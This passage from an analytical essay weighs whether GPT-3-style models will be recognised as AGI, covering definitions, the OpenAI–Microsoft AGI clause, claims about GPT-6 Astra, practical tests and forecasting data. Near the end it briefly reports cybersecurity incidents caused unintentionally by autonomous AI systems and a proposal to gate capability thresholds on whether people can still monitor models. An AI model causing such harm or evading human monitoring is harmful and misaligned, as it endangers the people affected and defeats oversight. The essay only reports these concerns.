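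Chen and colleagues have a better claim than the *Noema* essay to be using the original standard, because they require expert performance as well as breadth. But their standard changes during the argument. The philosopher Daniel Story noticed that they begin with the tasks humans can do and later accuse critics of human-centred bias for insisting on some of those tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, similarly objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Their reply about bodies uses an imaginary alien on the radio, which may be intelligent in a broad sense without being able to do almost everything a person can do. The reply therefore shows only that intelligence in the broad sense doesn't require a body.

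They also assume that people have general intelligence, setting aside the view that nobody does. The psychologist Steven Pinker holds a view close to that one, since he considers the concept meaningless. If he is right, a system can be better or worse at various things, but there is no answer to whether it is AGI.

Arguments about motives don't help much here, because someone can worry about jobs, or stand to profit from a product, and still be right about what a model can do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give four reasons why people are reluctant to acknowledge AGI: healthy doubt about the tests, commitment to other theories of AI, belief in human uniqueness, and worry about the economic effects. The education researcher Stephen Downes, who is otherwise sympathetic, thinks that only the doubt about tests is a good objection and that the other three are straw men.

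Even people who use the newest models disagree about which ability is missing. Goertzel, a pioneer of AI research, told Musser in September 2026 that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. A system that could do everything Goertzel can do, and do it faster, would meet almost any definition of AGI, so his case against Astra must rest on its lack of creativity.

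### What the argument implies for GPT-3

If generality is what matters, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue, GPT-3 is hard to exclude from AGI. Their essay is about the models of 2023, and GPT-3 lacked one of the five kinds of generality because it could handle only text. But it covered a huge range of topics and could learn tasks from its prompt, the ability they find especially significant. Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language".

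Sloan says that Brown and colleagues' 2020 paper "marks the AGI moment". GPT-3 beat specialised models on some language tasks and fell short of them on many others, so he is too generous in describing it as better than they were at a wide range of tasks. He is also sure that the 2020 researchers would call the large models of 2026 AGI if they were shown them. Perhaps they would, but that supports the claim for the 2026 models, not for GPT-3, whose limits the same researchers wrote about.

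Chen and colleagues' argument offers much less support for calling GPT-3 AGI. GPT-3 might reach their lowest tier, since it was literate and could keep up a conversation for a while. But it was far below the expert tier, since it could rarely add two five-digit numbers correctly. If their argument is sound, GPT-3 was not AGI but some of its successors are, and those successors are GPT-3-style only on the loose reading.

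On either version, the abilities would already exist, and the prediction would be only that people come to agree about them in the 2030s. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig forecast a later date, since "decades" from 2023, taken literally, means 2043 at the earliest.

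## Who could declare that AGI has arrived

No person or body has the authority to settle whether a language model is AGI. Astronomers have the International Astronomical Union, whose members voted in 2006 on what counts as a planet, but AI researchers have nothing similar. A developer could announce AGI, a panel could confirm it under a contract, or a testing organisation, scientific society or government could make the judgement. People might also start using the word without any announcement. In September 2026 several of these possible judges considered the same system within about a week and reached different conclusions.

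### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It presented the model as the beginning of the "AGI era", as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in an interview that people might eventually look back on this period as when AGI was created, potentially with Astra. He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived". A week after the release, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

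Brockman had come closer to a definition earlier in the year. R&D World reported that he described himself as "70 to 80% there" and expected AI to be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer within a couple of years, though still unevenly. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer software. That score is hard to reconcile with "almost any" task, unless Astra mostly failed tasks that people would also fail. OpenAI's public position was also unclear. Three days after the release, TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* ("OpenAI says it will achieve AGI by the end of the year") reported that an OpenAI executive still put the company 80% of the way there and expected an internal AGI system by the end of 2026.

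Huang had already declared that AGI had arrived, in an interview some months earlier. His standard then was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He conceded that 100,000 such agents had zero chance of building a company like Nvidia.

A developer has good evidence about its model because it can test it for as long as it likes before anyone else sees it. But OpenAI sells its models, and Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, so both gain if customers believe that AGI has arrived. A developer can also wait to define its standard until it can choose one that its model meets. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. A few months later, he and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they aimed to have a fully autonomous AI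 researcher by March 2028 and would define what that meant when the time came.

### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a good deal of money depended on when OpenAI reached AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison traces the arrangement to 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's rights would not extend to AGI, so somebody had to decide whether a system counted as AGI. For a time, that was up to OpenAI's nonprofit board. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* explains that the board's six members would apply the definition in OpenAI's charter.

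Microsoft had an interest in a harder test. In December 2024, The Information reported that it and OpenAI had agreed on one in an undisclosed 2023 contract. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

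The profit threshold makes sense as a settlement with investors, since it protected Microsoft's rights until Microsoft could expect its full return. It is a poor measure of intelligence, because profit depends on costs and competition as well as ability. If OpenAI alone sold a system that could do most office work, it might well earn $100 billion. If four rivals sold equally good systems, competition could push prices down towards running costs, and none of the five systems would meet the threshold. The reported wording also refers to the ability to earn the money rather than money already earned, so the two companies could have argued about business forecasts. OpenAI was making a loss at the time and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

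In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* noted that it was still unclear who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members and how they would decide. The panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration, so an outsider who thought that AGI had arrived could not ask it to decide. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the procedure had not changed, but did not publish the definition.

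Two months later they rewrote the terms, as Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April.

| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
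| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

The word AGI does not appear in Microsoft's announcement or in the matching one from OpenAI (2026). Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports this outright. They are very probably right about the payments and exclusivity. It is less certain that the provision on research methods is gone, because neither company has said what happened to it. If it survives, a verified declaration of AGI could still end Microsoft's access to those methods before 2030.

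Brockman spoke a little over four months after this change. Under the earlier terms, a formal declaration that Astra was AGI would have gone to the panel, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have ended if the panel had agreed. By September the payments no longer depended on the answer, so Brockman could give his opinion without costing anyone money, and Microsoft had much less reason to have experts check it.

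### The AGI Society's comparison

A body that runs a test can decide by a fixed rule. This makes the verdict clear, but people then argue about the rule instead, as they did when the organisers of the 2014 Turing test competition announced that Eugene Goostman had passed. ARC Prize had the best independent evidence on Astra, from the ARC-AGI-3 games, but declined to call the model AGI.

The AGI Society, which has an annual conference and a journal on the subject, instead compared Astra's published results with tests and frameworks researchers had proposed over several decades. Its central finding was that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." The society considered Astra's results evidence on several dimensions of general intelligence. These results included 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and, with the help of tools,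 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on other dimensions.

The society also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then put it into a formal language and verified it. Outside mathematicians still had to examine the proof. Even if it is correct, it is better evidence about what OpenAI can build than about whether Astra is AGI.

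For both Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace test requires a system to create something that its designers cannot account for from its design. It is based on Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century remark that a computing machine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The test suits programs that people write line by line. But the designers of a neural network often can't explain even an ordinary sentence it produces, so a model could pass because it is opaque rather than because it is original.

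### Coffee, a degree and a job

Three of the tests on the society's list are practical. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should be able to walk into an ordinary house it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the kitchen, the coffee, a mug and the coffee maker, and work out which buttons to press. Nearly any adult can do this, but it requires vision, movement, general knowledge and improvisation.

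Astra has no body, so it cannot take the coffee test by itself. An engineer could connect it to a robot, but a dropped mug might be the fault of the robot's hand rather than the model. A fairer version for a language model would let it watch through a camera and direct a person who does exactly what it asks. That would test the mental part of the task, which is the only part that counts under the definitions by Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues.

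In Ben Goertzel's robot student test, a machine enrols at a university, takes the same classes as the human students and earns a degree. Models already do well on many exam questions, but a degree takes years, and later courses depend on earlier ones. A model with fixed weights would have to use notes to carry what it learned in its first year into its final year. The test is therefore a good check on lasting memory, which GPT-5 lacked in Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment. It is also slow. The society published its comparison one week after Astra's release, whereas a developer would probably have replaced any model by the time it graduated.

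Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed the employment test in 2005. To pass, machines must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the share of jobs they can do acceptably measures progress. He hoped for general systems that could learn a job through teaching and experience, as a new employee does, rather than a separate program for every job. The test resembles OpenAI's definition of AGI, but machines need only perform acceptably, not outperform people.

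Nobody has published a score for Astra across all jobs. OpenAI measures how often its agents complete its own research tasks without human help, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the figures to October 2026. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. These figures are OpenAI's own and cover its agents in general, not Astra alone.

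They also show that a system that can do half of the tasks in a job is still a long way from being able to do the job. Suppose a week's work consists of five tasks, each of which depends on the one before, and an agent completes each with a probability of 46%. If the successes are independent, it gets through the week without help only 2% of the time (0.46⁵). That figure is too pessimistic, because a real agent could notice some of its mistakes and try again. OpenAI itself says that people remain central to its research.

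### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Gary Marcus, the critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, drew up ten tasks for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. According to the AGI Society, they specified that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, and Marcus returned to the list in his response to Huang. In shortened form, the tasks are:

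1. Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it without inventing anything.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about the characters and their motives, including what the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
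5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
10. Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

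There is some evidence that Astra can do two of these tasks. Its ARC-AGI-3 scores are relevant to the fourth, though those games are much smaller than most commercial ones. OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes work is relevant to the tenth, but it concerns a single proof, and the task requires a system that can handle any proof. If the internal model's solution is correct, that model might meet the ninth task, but Astra would not. The first task includes an unusually good test of humour, because the model has to react to a whole film rather than a one-line joke.

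Three of the ten tasks require prize-winning work, so a system that could do the other seven would still have to write a great book or screenplay or make a major discovery to reach the threshold of eight. Hardly any person could complete eight. That would be a serious defect in a definition of AGI, and Chen and colleagues reject universality for the same reason. But Marcus and Brundage offered the threshold as strong evidence of generality. A system that completes eight tasks has a very good claim to be AGI, though one that completes only five may still be as capable as most people.

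| Test | Astra's position |
|---|---|
| Imitation game | No result of its own; the AGI Society relies on earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace test | No result of its own; the AGI Society relies on earlier GPT models |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Not taken; Astra has no body |
| Robot student test | Not taken; Astra was too new to have earned a degree |
| Nilsson's employment test | No overall score; evidence only on particular kinds of task |
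| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | No verdict; partial evidence on two tasks |

Astra has therefore neither passed nor failed the coffee, student or employment test, or the set of ten tasks, so Huang's claim is unproven by these standards but not refuted.

### Governments, general usage and historians

A government could recognise AGI by putting a definition into law and telling an agency to apply it. The agency's decision would have legal force, unlike an announcement by a company or a scientific society. But lawmakers would have to choose among definitions that researchers dispute. If AGI status brought heavy legal obligations, companies that now hint that they have reached it would also have a reason to argue that their systems fall short.

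General usage, the standard behind Turing's 1950 prediction about thinking machines, needs no threshold, but the meaning of a word can change while the systems stay the same. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call superintelligence, or are asking whether a system is conscious or has a soul. If more people use the term in these stricter senses, new models may get no closer to being called AGI. Musser thinks that anyone who draws a precise line at this point will do so only because they have decided that enough is enough.

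The term may also fall out of use before anyone settles the question. In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders were talking mostly about what comes after AGI. At an Amazon conference in early December, Altman said that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). Anyone who accepts that description has little reason to declare that AGI has arrived, and OpenAI is unlikely to persuade anyone else of the smaller claim that it has built AGI.

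Brockman's remark about looking back relies on the judgement of later historians, as did the comparison between language models and ENIAC. Historians can date an event to long before the people involved agreed that it had happened. They might conclude in 2036 that AGI arrived in 2026, in which case it would be recognised in the 2030s but would have arrived earlier.

### Why agreement gets harder near the boundary

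The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has argued that disputes over a vague boundary increase as one gets closer to it. Nobody argued about whether a pocket calculator was AGI, because it failed every definition, and a system that outperformed every person at everything would meet nearly all of them. A system between these extremes meets some people's standards but not others', so people can disagree more about a better model than about a worse one.

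Ten judges who rate systems on the same 100-point scale could still disagree about whether a system is AGI if they set the bar at different scores, from 50 to 95 in steps of five. They would all say no to a system that scored 40. At 52, one would say yes. At 72, they would split five to five, which is the greatest possible disagreement. Above 95, they would all say yes. Real judges also dispute the measurements and the scale, so their disagreement can start earlier and last longer.

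The reception of Astra fits this pattern, but a lively dispute is only weak evidence that a system is close to AGI, because people also argue more when more money is involved or when a famous company makes a bold claim. Complete agreement may never come, since someone who agrees with Searle may never accept that a system is AGI, however high it scores.

### What a declaration would change

Recognising AGI had its clearest practical consequences under the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, but the companies have removed most or all of them. OpenAI's charter also commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting any project that comes close to building AGI before it does, if that project shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years as a typical trigger. According to Willison, the charter's text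 had not changed since at least March 2019.

The promise depends on a forecast about AGI, so OpenAI would have to act before anyone could verify that AGI had arrived. Suppose a rival thinks it has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI puts the chance at 40%. The rival will believe that the condition is met, but OpenAI will not, and the charter names no outside body to decide between them. OpenAI also judges whether the rival shares its values. Brockman's opinion bears on whether the promise still applies. If OpenAI built AGI with Astra, no other project can get there first, and the promise has lapsed. If Astra falls short, the promise still stands, and OpenAI should be watching its closest rivals to see whether it applies.

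A declaration would affect public policy mostly indirectly. It might persuade legislators to act sooner, or lead workers and investors to change their plans. It would not by itself bring a system under the main laws on advanced AI, because those laws use other criteria.

### Rules that do not depend on AGI

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, that gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³, which is about one-thirtieth of the threshold. Regulators can estimate the number of operations without a theory of intelligence, but it is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, since developers keep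 finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. The Act also allows the European Commission to designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or effects are comparable.

Under their own safety frameworks, companies test more directly for particular abilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and they add safeguards as those abilities grow. A model can be dangerous in one of these ways and still be far from general. For example, it might find serious flaws in a bank's software, yet retain nothing from the work the next day and fail most definitions of AGI.

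AI can thus pose serious risks before it is recognised as AGI, and companies have acted on those risks without such recognition. In September 2026, the month of Brockman's remark, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Later that year, Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" through misuse or a high degree of autonomy. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous systems can do unintentionally.

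OpenAI went further in an essay for ChatGPT's fourth anniversary at the end of November, proposing that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI named perplexity, used with other evaluations, as the most promising basis for the thresholds and described it as the closest approximation it had to a model's IQ.

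Perplexity normally means 2 raised to the power of a model's average penalty in bits per token, the same penalty that developers used to train GPT-3. An average penalty of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens for each prediction. If OpenAI uses the term this way, it wants to regulate systems beyond AGI partly by how well they predict text, which was Gwern's measure of progress in 2020. As with Gwern's argument, developers could not tell from perplexity which abilities a model will have, so they would still need to test for dangerous ones separately.

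## Forecasts of AGI in the 2030s

Forecasts of AGI range from 2027 to the second half of this century, partly because people are forecasting different events. A forecasting question normally comes with resolution criteria, the written conditions for counting it as answered, and stricter criteria usually mean a later date. Without criteria, nobody can grade the forecast. The *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027" and no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), asks how Benaich, who grades his own predictions every year, will grade that one. Benaich could call it right because a company has announced AGI, or wrong because no system can yet do most jobs.

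### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a website where members of the public submit forecasts, has two well-known questions about AGI, one on the first "weakly general AI" and the other on the first "general AI". Metaculus called the system simply "AGI" in an older version of the weaker question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Each question has four conditions, all of which a system must meet.

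| Question | Condition | Could a text-only model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which uses text only | Yes |
| | Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | Yes |
| | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | No, it cannot see the pages |
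| | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | No, it cannot see the screen |
| General AI | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine | No |
| | Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions | No |
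| | Average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many subjects, compiled by Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes |
| | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer | Yes |

A text-only model could meet only two conditions of each question, so it could satisfy neither question. Both questions also require a unified system that can, for example, explain its own reasoning on an exam problem, so a bundle of four specialised programs would not qualify as AGI.

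The conditions of the second question come from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question. That copy also requires at least 75% in every subject of the question set. The copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows that Metaculus had dropped this requirement by March 2026. The change made the question slightly easier, but its name stayed the same.

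A model trained on much of the web has probably read more than ten SAT exams, so it would fail the SAT condition even if it could prove new theorems. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four weaker conditions because it is the only one in which people are trying to make the system fail. Models have since passed short versions of that test.

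The stronger question resolves if someone demonstrates such a system, if its developers state confidently and credibly that it meets the conditions, or if a committee of the question's author and two AI experts votes that it does. The official date is the day somebody first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the committee votes years later.

### How the Metaculus dates have moved

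The median is the date by which the forecasters collectively give the event a 50% chance of having happened. The February 2025 figure below comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and the November 2025 figures come from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Both questions opened in 2020.

| Date of the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
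|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The median forecast for general AI moved three years later in nine months and almost two years earlier in the three months after July 2026. The release of GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, both in those three months, probably explain much of the second change. New forecasters joining could also explain part of it. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) avoids this problem by following individuals, and finds a similar pattern among forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026.

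A median also doesn't show how unsure the forecasters are. In October 2026, Metaculus put a quarter of the probability for general AI before late March 2028 and another quarter after October 2036. Drawing a straight line between the known points gives about a 42% chance of a date before 2030 and roughly a 40% chance of one in the 2030s, though the second figure depends on how the probability after October 2036 is spread out.

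Forecasters put a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI before 23 September 2026, a date already about a month past when the forecast was made. This makes sense if they thought a qualifying system might already exist and someone would confirm it later, though some had probably just not updated their answers.

### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and the proceeds go to charity. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Each of three judges interviews one computer and three people by text message, spending two hours with each candidate, for a total of 24 hours of conversation. All four candidates may invent a life story. Each judge then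 labels every candidate human or machine, and ranks the four from least to most human.

To pass a trial, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. If the judges could only guess which of the four was the machine, each would pick the computer a quarter of the time, and at least two would miss it in 84% of trials. The computer could still fail on the ranking, because every judge has to put somebody last. A session includes at least three trials, and the published rules do not specify how many the computer must pass.

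A text-only model could not satisfy either of Metaculus's two questions, but it could win the bet. Kapor argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* that this would not happen, because people can't put much of what they know into words and a machine therefore can't get it from books. The passes in five- and fifteen-minute tests weaken his argument but don't settle the bet, since two hours gives a determined judge far more time to look for such knowledge.

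In October 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning his Turing test bet. About a month later, the markets listed with Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* gave him between 52% and 55%. Both sites were forecasting the same event under the same rules, so differences in criteria can't explain the whole gap. Kurzweil expected a long period of doubtful claims before a machine passed.

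### A panel that forecasts its own agreement

Most forecasting questions are about when a system will exist, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked about recognition directly. In April and May 2026 it asked a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it did.

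The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This definition is much harder to meet than OpenAI's standard of "most economically valuable work", because a system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but only the average psychotherapist would fail.

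The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' figures give a rough overall probability for each date:

- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%

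The chance for the 2030s alone is a little lower than 20%, because part of it falls before 2030.

This arithmetic is flawed because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 50%, 90% and 10%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives chances of agreement by 2050 of 47.5%, 72% and 4%, with a median of 47.5%.

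The panel's question also combines what AI will be able to do with what the panel will think of it. An expert who expects a qualifying system in 2040 might still answer 2045, to allow for colleagues who are slow or unwilling to recognise it. The forecast is therefore unusually relevant to a prediction about recognition, but 2050 is not the panel's estimate of when AGI will arrive.

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, judged by a machine's performance in an adversarial test. The panel's figures imply about 20% by almost the same date. The two groups consist of different people, but with a gap this large, their forecasts are unlikely to describe the same event under any definition of AGI.

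### What AI researchers expected in 2024, and one researcher in 2020

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the year by which researchers saw a 50% chance of such AI existing was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. Those latest results were published in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, so their forecasts don't account for the models of 2025 and 2026.

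AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the 50% date was 2098. The two answers contradict each other, because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains a similar gap in the 2023 survey, between 2047 and 2116, by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. That can't be the whole explanation, because AI Impacts' definition requires only that such machines "could be built". People seem to find it easier to imagine a machine that does any task than one that replaces surgeons, judges and childminders.

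The 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents, and the 2024 survey had 1,580, with a response rate of about 10%. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled. The 2042 date would fit the prediction fairly well, but a change in the question's wording moved it by 56 years.

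GPT-3 influenced the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan's 2020 forecast of AGI, which he defined as a system that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. In 2015, he had put the chance of AGI at 10% by 2045 and 50% by 2050. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020), he changed this to 10% by 2035 and 50% by 2045, and kept his 90% date at 2070. A straight line between the new 10% and 50% figures gives about 30% by 2040, so even his revised forecast implied that AGI would probably not arrive before then.

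Irpan had changed his mind before people began to experiment with GPT-3, but the model prompted him to explain why. It had learned a surprising range of abilities from unlabelled text, which removed a bottleneck he had expected. He also raised the share of progress he credited to computing power from 50% to 65%. He said the specific years in his forecast came from a gut feeling.

### Whether forecasters have been too slow

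*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with about 18 months of results. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. According to Todd, superforecasters predicted some of the slowest progress, AI experts were more accurate, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic.

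The panel's 2026 survey showed the same pattern. One question was about the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research organisation METR added a model to its results that reached 3.1 hours.

These errors are a good reason to move the panel's 2050 date earlier, but it is hard to say by how much. Nearly all of them concern benchmarks and revenue, while the panel defines AGI by performance across whole occupations, for which progress on benchmarks is a weaker guide. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Forecasters may also overcorrect. Metaculus's median for general AI was already April 2030 in early 2025, and forecasters initially pushed it back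 by three years in response to later events.

### Whether the first recognised AGI will be a language model

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive don't specify what kind of system it will be. Another Metaculus question, Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, had a median answer of 95% in November 2025. Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers. It includes language models, but also programs that play Go, control robots or predict the shapes of proteins, so the 95% is an upper limit on the forecasters' confidence in language models. The mean was lower, at 84.8%, which shows that a minority had serious doubts even about deep learning.

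Yann LeCun thinks text is too poor a source for human-level intelligence and expects progress from systems that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data. Such systems would still use deep learning, so if he is right, the forecasters who said 95% will also be right, but the prediction about GPT-3-style models will be wrong. Gary Marcus's doubts go further, since he thinks neural networks need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols.

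Other researchers share some of these doubts. Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that, in a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Voss adds that, in 2024, François Chollet said the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. Results on Chollet's own ARC-AGI tests have since become evidence against these doubts, at least for systems that add reasoning and other software to a language model.

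A smaller and more recent poll suggests that opinion is divided. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Just over half (52.4%) thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. But 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18% of the sample must therefore have thought that a breakthrough was necessary and that it would come within five years or had already happened.

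The case for language models rests mainly on their record. Todd identified four sources of progress in 2025: training on more text, reinforcement learning, letting models reason for longer, and building software around them to make agents. All four have continued to work. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made a forecast that anticipated the recent progress in mathematics, and Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy". That mistake makes Marcus's judgement of what language models can't do less reliable, though he could still be right about what AGI requires. However, only the first of Todd's four sources was part of GPT-3, so the record supports the loose reading of "GPT-3-style" much more than the strict one.

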